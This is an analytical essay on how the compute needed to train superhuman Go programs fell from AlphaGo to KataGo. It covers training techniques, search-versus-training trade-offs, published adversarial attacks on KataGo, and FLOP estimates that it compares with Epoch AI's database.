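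Wu also changed KataGo's training to give extra weight to positions where the search disagreed strongly with the policy. In the earlier two-move example, the policy term of the loss was 1.33 against a minimum of 0.50, and the difference of 0.83 measures the disagreement. Where the search agrees with the policy, the difference is zero and the policy has little to learn. KataGo spreads half the training weight evenly across positions and distributes the other half in proportion to this difference.

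The volunteers' run was still going in 2026.

### Gumbel AlphaZero: learning from very few playouts

KataGo's full searches still used hundreds of playouts. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published Gumbel AlphaZero, which can learn from far smaller searches because it no longer trains the policy to match each move's share of the playouts.

With few playouts, that share can be misleading. In the two-move example, the first five playouts all go to A, although B is better. A program that stopped after two playouts would train its policy to always play A, which is worse than the policy it started with.

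Gumbel AlphaZero avoids this in three steps:

1. It adds a random number, from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability and keeps the few moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing several different moves at random in proportion to the policy.
2. It divides the playouts equally among these moves, drops the worse half, and repeats this until one move is left. Each move's score combines its total from the first step with the value the search has found.
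3. It trains the policy towards probabilities proportional to p(m) · exp(s · q(m)), where p(m) is the old probability, q(m) the move's value, and s the weight given to values. Moves that received no playouts get an estimated value.

With two playouts in the example, A and B get one each and return 0.1 and 0.5. If s is 5, A's weight is 0.8 · e^0.5 = 1.32 and B's is 0.2 · e^2.5 = 2.44. Dividing B's weight by the total gives B a target of 0.65, up from 0.2. If the values are accurate, the new policy is on average at least as good as the old one, no matter how few playouts the program makes.

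The researchers matched the best earlier results in Go and chess, and did much better than the older method when both used few playouts. On the 9 by 9 board, their method learned Go with only two playouts a move. Two playouts may not be the setting that needs the least compute on the full board, since weaker training targets may take many more games to reach the same strength. But Wu's argument for searches of several hundred playouts is based on experiments with the old target, so it may not hold for the new one.

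### Jang's rebuild for a few thousand dollars

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher formerly at Google and 1X Technologies, spent a sabbatical building a Go program called AutoGo with AI coding tools. In a May 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, he said the company Prime Intellect had donated about $10,000 for computing. He spent about $4,000 on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final run, and kept some of the rest to run the program online. DeepMind's published totals don't allow the same comparison between research and final-run compute.

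Jang used workstation GPUs from Nvidia's Ada and Blackwell generations, much newer than the V100. He said that about half as many Blackwell cards could replace KataGo's V100s. His preliminary total is 3,000 GPU-hours, or 125 GPU-days. That is a quarter of KataGo's 2019 figure, but his GPUs did more arithmetic per day.

Anthropic's AI model Claude ran the experiments. In *AutoGo*, the project's code repository, Jang describes asking Claude for an experiment and then giving feedback as Claude interpreted the data. Claude either adjusted the program repeatedly to improve a single measure, such as prediction error or moves per second, or ran a one-off experiment to answer a question. The project included more than 200 experiments over about four months. According to the podcast's introduction, AI models were already good at running experiments and tuning settings, but did poorly at choosing the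 next question and getting out of dead ends.

#### How strong the program is

Jang reports that his best model won 80 of 104 games (77%) against the latest stable KataGo release. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 210 Elo points, with a plausible range of 140 to 300.

This doesn't establish that AutoGo is the stronger Go player. Jang's summary of the result gives no search size for either program, and the same network can be far weaker with fewer playouts. He also trained the version he put online specifically to beat KataGo, using *best-response training*, in which the opponent stays fixed and the learner is rewarded only for beating it. The learner may get better at Go in general, or it may find mistakes that only this opponent makes. Wang and colleagues' attacking programs beat KataGo by exploiting such mistakes, but lost to human amateurs. AutoGo may be much better than those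 programs, but only games against other strong opponents could show that.

AutoGo's public page describes the network as "trained from self-play", but Jang said in the interview that he was still checking whether his program could learn from nothing.

#### What KataGo supplied

The 77% model probably also learned from KataGo. If so, its $3,000 run can't be compared directly with KataGo's 2019 run, which started from random weights. AutoGo had a strong opponent to train against from the start, and producing that opponent had taken thousands of GPU-days.

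Jang acknowledged this shortcut on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that doing something first always takes much more compute than catching up, because later developers can copy from a working system. The AlphaZero team had no such system and cared more about getting a result than about minimizing compute.

The shortcut probably also explains why Jang could leave out several of KataGo's techniques. He found that extra training targets were unnecessary with a strong starting point and that varying the number of playouts made little difference. Both techniques help KataGo learn more from self-play, and a program that trains against a strong opponent needs them less. Jang said his findings were preliminary and had not been peer-reviewed, so they don't contradict Wu's ablations.

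Small boards did help, because a program can quickly learn to judge finished positions on a 9 by 9 board, even from random games, and a suitable network can carry that knowledge over to the full board. Jang expected this to shorten the early phase of learning from scratch considerably. That fits Wu's finding that KataGo learned slightly faster at first when it trained on several board sizes.

#### What did not work

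Jang had hoped to replace KataGo's special techniques with a simpler recipe and more compute. He tried transformers, the networks behind current language models, which can relate any point on the board directly to any other, but he could not make them better than residual networks. The convolutions in a residual network are built to focus on neighbouring points, while a transformer has to learn from data that those points matter, which is a disadvantage on a small budget.

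He also tried to use scaling laws, formulas fitted to how performance changes with network size, data and compute. But he started while his search code still had a bug, so he was fitting curves to bad training data. He concluded that a developer needs a working program before using such curves to guide its design.

In another experiment, Jang picked stored positions at random and searched them again with the current network instead of playing new games. This kept the GPUs busy and worked moderately well, but he judged it too complex to release. It also wastes some of the network's capacity on positions the current program would never reach.

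Jang writes that he wasted a lot of time on software for distributing jobs across machines before going back to simple remote commands. He also recommends alternating between playing games and training until both are stable, and only then running them at the same time.

### Which savings carried over to chess

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program from random weights without human games, so his project is closer to KataGo's 2019 run than Jang's is. Training took 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, or 20 GPU-days, and produced 3.25 million games with an estimated 100 billion playouts.

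Wu's equivalent queries allow a rough comparison between Braun's run and KataGo's. Braun's final network has 14 blocks and 160 channels, and a chessboard has 64 squares, while a Go board has 361 points. One evaluation of Braun's network therefore takes about a twentieth as much arithmetic as one equivalent query. Braun's whole run comes to at most about 5 billion equivalent queries, a sixth of the total for KataGo's first run.

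Braun describes KataGo as the closest practical precedent for his project. He kept some of its techniques and had to replace others.

| KataGo technique | Braun's chess program |
|---|---|
| Global pooling | Kept, in every second block |
| Predicting the next move's search result | Kept, with the same weight of 0.15 |
| Starting with smaller networks | Kept |
| Mixing fast and full searches | Tested, with a warning that its value depends on the game |
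| Predicting ownership and score | No equivalent in chess; predicts the remaining length of the game |

Fast searches help KataGo because they let it finish more games. Chess games are shorter than Go games, so each result takes less compute. Braun argues that the best way to split compute between finishing games and searching positions may therefore differ between chess and Go.

He also considered tuning his chess settings on 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 Go, which would have taken less compute. In trials, the games were short, the first player had a large advantage, and the network quickly learned to predict the winner. He decided that settings tuned on these small boards were unlikely to suit chess.

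Several changes Braun tried improved one part of the system without producing a stronger player. A faster search, for example, helps only if the program then finishes more games and gets useful training positions from them. Wu had avoided this problem in his ablations by measuring playing strength directly. Braun did not measure the gain from every technique in the final design separately, and he attributes the result to the whole system. His design therefore shows that KataGo's pooling and extra predictions can be used in chess, but not how much compute they save there.

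The finished program, using 100,000 playouts a move, scored 53% against the chess engine Stockfish 13, which was limited to 200,000 positions a move. Braun converts this into a rating of 3,251, compared with about 1,660 for the same network without search. The rating scale is based on Stockfish under fixed search limits, so these ratings can't be compared with human ratings or Go Elo ratings. Stockfish normally examines far more than 200,000 positions a move, and Braun doesn't claim to have matched it at full strength.

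## How much search superhuman play needs

Braun's chess program gained about 1,600 rating points by making 100,000 playouts a move instead of relying on its network alone. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 points from search. Silver and colleagues rated the 40-day version at 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and at 3,055 when it played the move its policy gave the highest probability. With that gap, the program would win about one game in 200,000 without search against itself with search.

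AlphaGo Zero probably ran between 10,000 and 40,000 playouts in five seconds, judging by its speed in self-play. Each doubling of the search therefore added roughly 150 Elo points on average.

The network without search still nearly matched AlphaGo Fan, because it had learned in training much of what AlphaGo Fan worked out by searching during its games. A developer can therefore reach a given strength by training a program for longer or by letting it search for longer when it plays.

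### The exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of extra training replaces. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size. It also has a fixed standard of comparison, because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9.

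Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other, then rated them on a scale where perfect play is zero. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total on gaming cards.

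The curve for each board size shows the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. It starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, so doubling it adds about 150. Each extra row on the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones.

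The programs in these tests searched 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search on the 9 by 9 board from one position to 512. A program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength, until the search was down to a single position.

For example, suppose a program takes 1,000 units of compute to train and one unit for each game it plays. At Jones's rate, the three programs below are equally strong.

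| Training | Per game | Total for 10 games | Total for 1,000 games | Total for 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 250 | 15,100 | 1,500,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| 10,000 | 1/15 | 10,001 | 10,067 | 16,667 |

The program with the least training uses the least total compute for up to about 64 games, and the one with the most training uses the least beyond about 9,600 games. A team preparing for a five-game match therefore has good reason to rely on search, within the time limit. A program like KataGo, which many people use to analyse their games, justifies much more training.

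Jones had expected the same amount of compute to improve play much more in search than in training, and the rate surprised him. He suggests that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might arise.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that training compute improves play in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but it relies on Jones's result for the trade-off between training and search. Hex on a small board is much simpler than Go, so the rate Jones found for Hex may not hold for Go.

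### How many playouts KataGo needs

In the appendices to their study of attacks on KataGo, Wang and colleagues estimated the program's strength at different amounts of search. They rated the strongest network at the time, which had 40 blocks, on the scale a website uses for professional players. The world's top player was then rated 3,845.

| Playouts per move | Estimated rating | Comparable human level |
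|---|---|---|
| None | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Top 500 in the world |
| 512 | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the top player |

The paper concludes that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 playouts a move. Linear interpolation between the last two rows of the table gives it an Elo rating of about 4,020 at 128 playouts, enough to win nearly three games in four against the top human player.

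These ratings depend on a chain of comparisons, since KataGo had not played rated games against top professionals. Wang and colleagues started from the ELF OpenGo prototype, which used 80,000 playouts a move and won all 20 of its games against professionals. They assumed it would win at least 90% of games against the best human, which gives it a rating of 4,245. They added 150 points for ELF's final network and assumed KataGo's 2019 network was equally strong with the same amount of search. They then subtracted 834 points for reducing that network's search to 1,600 visits. The newer network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the older one at 1,600 visits, so they subtracted another 823.

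The evidence for the assumed 90% win rate is weak. Twenty straight wins show only that the rate is at least about 83%, with 95% confidence, and using that figure would lower every rating in the table by about 120 points. KataGo would still be far above any human at 512 playouts, but only slightly ahead at 128.

The estimates could instead understate KataGo's strength at small searches. Games among related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength, and the chain starts with a strong program and works down. As a separate check, KataGo bots without search ranked between 31st and 35th on the KGS server, among human players from Europe's top 100. Wang and colleagues caution that people play less seriously online and that some may cheat by using a program.

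The same figures can be roughly compared with Jones's exchange rate for Hex. By interpolation, the newer network needs about 34 playouts to match the older one at 1,600 visits. Each of its evaluations takes nearly five times as much arithmetic as one by the 15-block network that stood in for the 2019 version, so playing compute fell about tenfold. Training compute had grown at least thirtyfold, which in Hex would have cut playing compute about 55-fold. Extra training therefore saved less playing compute in Go, although KataGo's developers were trying to make it stronger, not to minimise its search.

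### What one graphics card can do

A user benchmark, *KataGo speeds of different hardwares*, gives about 6,500 visits a second for an 18-block KataGo network on one RTX 4070, a gaming card. Speed depends heavily on the software. *KataGo First Benchmarks* (2023) lists 1,184 visits a second on the same card model with one software library and about 450 with another.

In one second, even the slowest of these setups makes more than three times 128 visits, and the fastest makes about 50 times 128. The fastest figure somewhat overstates the card's performance, because it requires 80 parallel search threads, and a search of a given size is weaker when it runs on more threads. The 18-block network also needs only a little over half as much arithmetic per evaluation as the network Wang and colleagues rated.

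According to Okun's report, AlphaGo Lee examined 100,000 moves a second, or about six million a minute, running on 48 TPUs. That is about 15 times the rate of the fastest setup on one gaming card, the RTX 4070. The number of chips is a poor measure of the compute saved, because the RTX 4070 is a much newer design than the TPU.

Counting arithmetic operations allows a comparison between systems that ran on different chips. KataGo's 40-block network needs about three times as much arithmetic per position as AlphaGo Lee's networks did, but KataGo uses only 128 playouts, tens of thousands of times fewer than AlphaGo Lee's six million. By this estimate, a superhuman KataGo move takes about 14,000 times less arithmetic than AlphaGo Lee used in a minute. The saving at equal strength was probably smaller, since AlphaGo Lee may not have needed a full minute of search to beat a champion.

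### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo in July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026, in a series marking ten years since Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. No human had won an official series against KataGo before, according to The Korea Times. Shin had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, a handicap that Korea JoongAng Daily values at roughly 18 points.

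| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Segye Ilbo's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* reports that the online Go platform Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 gaming cards. Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If these are playouts, that is about 200 times Wang and colleagues' threshold for superhuman play.

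At 1,300 a second, though, four cards together would search only a fifth as fast as the single RTX 4070 in the fastest benchmark. KataGo's newest network could explain the low speed, because it needs about nine times as much arithmetic per evaluation as the 18-block network. The press reports don't say which network Tygem used.

Shin won the series with a large head start, so the result doesn't show that he is level with KataGo in an even game. Programs estimated that he was 18.5 points ahead and had a 99% chance of winning before he made a move. KataGo still won the first game, and it gained about 14 points on him in the second and seven in the third, both of which it lost. Either gain would normally be enough to win an even game. Before the match, Shin said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo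 2-1*.

Two stones may not be enough for Shin to win most games against KataGo. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win a three-game series about one time in five. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with this handicap. He had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice games with two stones, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Segye Ilbo reports that other professionals had lost nearly all their two-stone practice games against KataGo and that some had lost with four stones.

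Shin's months of studying KataGo helped. In the second game he steered it into a standard corner sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, which left less room for complicated fighting, where he expected to lose points.

### Programs that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs

Elo ratings assume that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. Wang and colleagues trained two programs, which they call adversaries, to attack KataGo. Both violate that assumption because they beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs.

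Each adversary started from random weights and trained by AlphaZero's method, except that it played against KataGo networks with fixed weights instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, the adversary took a move from KataGo's policy network, so it could look for lines that KataGo would follow. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. Training began against early, weak KataGo networks and moved to stronger ones as the adversary started winning. The adversaries' network was tiny, with 6 blocks and 96 channels.

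The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring, which doesn't remove dead stones the way human players do. KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for following human conventions, which some observers suspected were the reason it passed. The attack mostly fails once KataGo searches. When KataGo had a hard-coded rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

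The second adversary, trained against KataGo with this rule in place, also beats KataGo when KataGo searches. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary used 600 visits a move in these matches, which were against KataGo without the passing rule.

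| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo resist this attack, but slowly. These win rates imply that the adversary's Elo lead fell from about 620 points to 160 as KataGo's search grew 2,400-fold, or about 40 points per doubling. The 2019 network gained about 150 points per doubling between 1,600 and 80,000 visits. The true effect may be larger, because the biggest search ran on 1,024 threads. Even at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo is not safe from the attack. In normal games, it can outplay champions with one second per move on a gaming card.

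Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of the compute used to train the KataGo network it beat. An earlier snapshot with about half that training won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but the later games each took a lot of compute because KataGo was using up to 131,072 visits a move.

People can use the attack too: Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move. KataGo is therefore superhuman against players who try to win by good play, but not against someone who knows this weakness.

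The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But other players have since used the ring attack by hand to beat ELF and other leading programs.

#### Attempts to defend KataGo

The rule against early passing introduced a new weakness. In a *seki*, a standoff between two groups, whoever plays first loses their stones, so neither player should move there. KataGo with the rule often couldn't pass, so it played into the standoff and lost its stones. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary learned to set up such positions.

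From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The trained adversary's win rate fell steadily over the following months. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo's new 60-block network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against networks that had learned this defence. It then won 47% of 400 games against the 60-block network at 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way. KataGo had learned to stop one version of the attack but still could not judge such positions reliably.

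The extra training took 1,155 GPU-days, more than twice as much compute as KataGo's 2019 run. The attack needed more compute for each gain in win rate than it had against undefended networks. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute.

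## How far training compute fell, counted in one unit

KataGo and ELF OpenGo both trained on V100s, so their GPU-years are directly comparable. DeepMind's programs generated their games on TPUs, so comparing them with KataGo means converting every run into FLOP. The totals are easiest to give in zettaFLOP, each of which is 10^21 floating-point operations.

### Counting AlphaGo Zero's operations

Nearly all the arithmetic in these networks takes place in the convolution layers. For each number it computes, a layer with 256 channels multiplies 9 × 256 inputs (256 each for the point itself and its eight neighbours) by learned weights and adds up the products. A multiplication and an addition count as two FLOP, the convention in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models. A layer that computes 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points therefore takes

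2 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 361 ≈ 426 million FLOP

With two layers per block, one evaluation takes about 17 billion FLOP in a 20-block network and 34 billion in a 40-block one. At 200 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run comes to

4.9 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 playouts × 17 billion FLOP ≈ 27 zettaFLOP

The 40-day run, which played 29 million games with the larger network, comes to about 320. Training on a position takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, but weight updates still add less than 1% to either total.

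DeepMind did not publish the average length of a game. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes 211 moves, while the timing of AlphaZero's two runs implies 146 and 201. If the average were 150 moves, both AlphaGo Zero totals would be a quarter lower.

The speed of the chips provides a check on the DeepMind totals. AlphaZero made 4,000 playouts a second in self-play, apparently on one TPU per game. At 17 billion FLOP each, that is 68 trillion operations a second, or 74% of the first-generation TPU's rated speed. This is possible but leaves little spare capacity, so some playouts probably needed no new evaluation, for example because the search had already reached the same position by a different order of moves. For this reason, Wu reduces his count for ELF by 20%. The DeepMind totals are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

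### KataGo's total from its GPU time

KataGo used four network sizes, several board sizes and searches of varying length, so estimating its training compute from GPU time is simpler than counting operations. Each of its V100 GPUs could perform at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If they averaged 30% of that over 513 GPU-days, the main run took 1.7 zettaFLOP.

The 30% utilization is an assumption, and Epoch AI uses a lower range, 5 to 20%, when it estimates the cost of reinforcement learning for recent models. The figure can be checked against ELF, which trained on the same type of GPU. ELF played about 17 million games to reach its final network, and those games took 92 zettaFLOP by the method used for AlphaGo Zero. Its 74 GPU-years would have supplied 292 zettaFLOP at full rated speed, so the GPUs ran at about 31% of peak, or 25% after Wu's deduction from the 92 zettaFLOP. Dividing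 ELF's reduced total by Wu's ratio of 50 gives 1.5 zettaFLOP for KataGo, close to the estimate from GPU time.

KataGo's searches give an upper limit on its training compute. The program stored 241 million positions, each from a full search, and ran about three fast searches for each full one. If every visit in these searches had been a new evaluation, the total would be 3.8 zettaFLOP, and the GPUs would have had to run at 69% of their peak speed. Many of the visits must have reused earlier results, and the true total is probably between 1 and 3 zettaFLOP.

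| Run | Games | Playouts per move | FLOP per evaluation | ZettaFLOP | Multiple of KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Unpublished | Unpublished | 10 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 17 billion | 27 | 16 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 34 billion | 320 | 190 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 21 million | 800 | 17 billion | 57 | 34 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 140 million | 800 | 17 billion | 380 | 220 |
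| ELF OpenGo | 17 million | 1,600 | 17 billion | 92 | 54 |
| KataGo, 2019 | 4.2 million | Varied | Varied | 1.7 | 1 |

The 2017 AlphaZero figure is certainly a little too high, because 5,000 TPUs running at full rated speed for 34 hours could have done at most 56 zettaFLOP. If games averaged 146 moves, the total is 42 zettaFLOP. The other totals are probably right to within a factor of two.

KataGo used between 16 and 220 times less training compute than earlier runs, depending on which run it is compared with. Only the comparison with ELF is based on games between the two programs. DeepMind's programs have never played KataGo or ELF in public, so nobody knows whether the three-day AlphaGo Zero, which used less than a third of ELF's compute, was as strong as ELF. If it was, KataGo reduced the compute needed to reach that strength by a factor of 16, rather than the factor of 50 given by the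 comparison with ELF.

### Why Epoch AI's database gives far lower figures

Epoch AI's database, the usual source for comparisons of this kind, lists training compute of 0.38 zettaFLOP for AlphaGo Fan, 1.9 for AlphaGo Lee, 0.34 for AlphaGo Master, 0.65 for AlphaGo Zero, 0.11 for AlphaZero and 0.023 for KataGo. On these figures, training compute peaked with AlphaGo Lee and had fallen 80-fold by KataGo in 2019.

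The figures for the self-taught programs appear to leave out self-play. They nearly match the compute for the weight updates alone, which is the number of positions trained on, times the FLOP per evaluation, times three.

| Program | Weight updates alone | Epoch AI's figure | Including self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 0.65 | 0.65 | 320 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 57 |
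| KataGo, final network size | 0.023 | 0.023 | 1.7 |

The listed total for AlphaZero would mean that DeepMind's 5,000 TPUs ran at about 0.2% of their rated speed. The omission likely comes from the general formula in Epoch AI's guide, which multiplies the compute needed for one training example by the number of examples. That works for a model trained on existing text or images, but a self-taught Go program also has to produce its examples, which takes nearly all the compute.

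An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each took more than 100 zettaFLOP to train, over ten times as much as any model before them. This estimate agrees with the count for the 40-day run. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records updated guidance on estimating compute, which may have led to the lower numbers.

AlphaGo Fan's entry is consistent with its GPU time. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* gives a rated speed of 5 to 10 trillion operations a second for the GPUs in large projects of the time, and assumes that programs ran at a third of that speed. At that rate, the four GPU-years that DeepMind reported for training AlphaGo Fan's networks come to 0.2 to 0.4 zettaFLOP. Generating the value network's training games may have added as much as 0.3 zettaFLOP. The database therefore covers at least half of AlphaGo Fan's compute but less than 2% of the compute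 for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo, so its series can't show how Go's training compute changed.

### Measured from AlphaGo Lee, the fall may be small

The 50-fold saving is measured against ELF, a 2019 program that used DeepMind's 2017 method. DeepMind has not published enough to calculate AlphaGo Lee's training compute, so the fall since the match in Seoul can't be calculated either. Hernandez and Brown (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* when they looked for a starting point in Go.

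The most important missing number is how many playouts AlphaGo Lee ran per move in self-play. Its two networks together took about 10 billion FLOP per position. If it played 30 million games, as many as DeepMind generated for AlphaGo Fan's value network, the games would have taken 0.06 zettaFLOP with one evaluation per move and about 60 zettaFLOP with 1,000 playouts per move. Epoch AI's figure of 1.9 zettaFLOP corresponds to roughly 30 playouts per move. The widest error band in Epoch AI's guide, meant for estimates that rest on credible guesses, is a factor of 31 in each direction. Applied to 1.9 zettaFLOP, it gives almost the same range.

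KataGo's 1.7 zettaFLOP falls well inside that range. AlphaGo Lee may have used 35 times as much compute as KataGo, or only a small fraction as much. The two used about the same amount according to Epoch AI's central figure.

But KataGo kept training well past AlphaGo Lee's probable level, so comparing the two at equal strength favors KataGo more. The self-taught programs' published milestones convert to the same unit as follows.

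| Level reached | Program | ZettaFLOP |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 13 |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaZero, 2017 run | 13 |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaZero, 2018 run | 40 |
| Strong professional or slightly better | Leela Zero | 2.7 |
| Strong professional or slightly better | KataGo, first run | 0.5 |
| Strong professional or slightly better | KataGo, main run | At most 0.3 |
| ELF's final network | ELF OpenGo | 92 |
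| ELF's final network | KataGo, main run | 1.7 |

If "strong professional or slightly better" roughly describes AlphaGo Lee, KataGo's main run needed at least 40 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero to reach that level. It needed perhaps a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for AlphaGo Lee. If the low end of the range for AlphaGo Lee is correct, however, KataGo needed more compute than AlphaGo Lee did.

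The levels are only loosely equivalent, because they depend on how much each program searches. Wu labels KataGo's day-7.5 network superhuman at 1,600 visits, but Wang and colleagues' chain of ratings puts even the final 2019 network nearly 300 points below the best human at that search size. AlphaGo Lee searched with 48 TPUs in Seoul, and KataGo's early networks would also have played better on that hardware.

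AlphaGo Lee also had an advantage that a FLOP count leaves out. Okun's report says AlphaGo Lee's networks trained on hundreds of thousands of games by skilled human players, while KataGo had to learn good play without them. Even if training the two programs took the same compute, KataGo's method had replaced those human games without using more.

A program can reach this level without search during training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, which learns from random play to estimate how good each move is and reuses stored games. Liu and Wang rate it as comparable to AlphaGo. Its training took seven GPUs five months, or over 1,000 GPU-days, about twice as many as KataGo's main run used to reach a higher level. The two programs may have used different GPUs, but there is no sign that QZero lowered the compute needed for this strength.

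### Taking the factor of 50 apart

Wu's six ablation factors multiply to 9.1, with the general techniques contributing a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones a factor of 2.6. Dividing the 50-fold reduction by 9.1 leaves a factor of about 5.5 that the ablation runs don't account for. Several things could have caused it, and the effects of two of them can be roughly estimated.

Tian and colleagues estimated that ELF's run could have been half as long. So up to a factor of two in the gap between ELF and KataGo comes from how they set up their run rather than from an improvement in KataGo.

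KataGo also saved compute by starting with a small network and enlarging it during training. The ablations don't measure this saving, because every run kept the growing network. The dates on which KataGo changed networks suggested a saving of up to 2.7 times, but small networks leave much of a GPU idle. Counting the positions stored at each network size gives a lower figure. The searches behind those positions total about 350 billion visits, but with the smaller networks they used only as much compute as 220 billion visits with the final network, a saving of about 1.5 times.

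Together these two leave a factor of about 1.8, which has several possible causes:

- **Smaller searches.** The ablation runs compared KataGo's mixed searches with fixed ones of 100 to 600 playouts. ELF used 1,600, and no run measured what that cost.
- **Changes without an ablation run.** KataGo averaged the weights of successive snapshots of its network, for example, and cut the learning rate tenfold on day 17.5 to gain strength at the end.
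- **Tuning and bug fixes.** These had already saved between 25% and 60% of the GPU time between KataGo's first two runs.
- **Techniques that help more later on.** Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because the benefit of several techniques was still growing when the ablation runs stopped. If each of the six factors were a third larger, they would explain the whole 50.
- **Scale.** ELF had to coordinate 2,000 GPUs, which causes delays and overhead that a run on fewer than 30 mostly avoids. Wu did not have the resources to copy ELF's set-up and measure this.

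Together, the candidate causes could easily explain more than a factor of 5.5, so the gap isn't evidence of an undiscovered technique. But because of the gap, no one can reliably say how much of the 50-fold reduction came from each cause.

A factor of 50 is too high for problems other than Go. Dividing out ELF's possible factor of two and the factor of 2.6 from Go-specific techniques leaves about 10, which still includes tuning and differences in engineering. Compared with the three-day AlphaGo Zero, the ratio is 16, less than twice the ablation product. The six techniques would explain most of that ratio if the three-day AlphaGo Zero matched ELF's strength.

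### OpenAI's eightfold saving for AlphaZero

Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, measured progress in algorithms separately from progress in hardware by fixing a level of performance and counting how much arithmetic successive methods needed to reach it. Their main case was AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks for image recognition. They retrained later networks, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, and multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images processed in training. Between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed fell 44-fold, equivalent to halving every 16 months.

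They did not retrain anything for Go. They took a 4.4-fold difference in total training compute between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero from *AI and Compute*, and found that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 weight updates:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

The two halves of this calculation seem to refer to different versions of AlphaGo Zero. The OpenAI analysis puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 300,000 times AlexNet's, or about 140 zettaFLOP. This fits the 40-day run to within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for, but it is five times too high for the three-day run. The strength comparison probably refers to the three-day version, which was much weaker than the 40-day one and was the only version AlphaZero played in its published matches.

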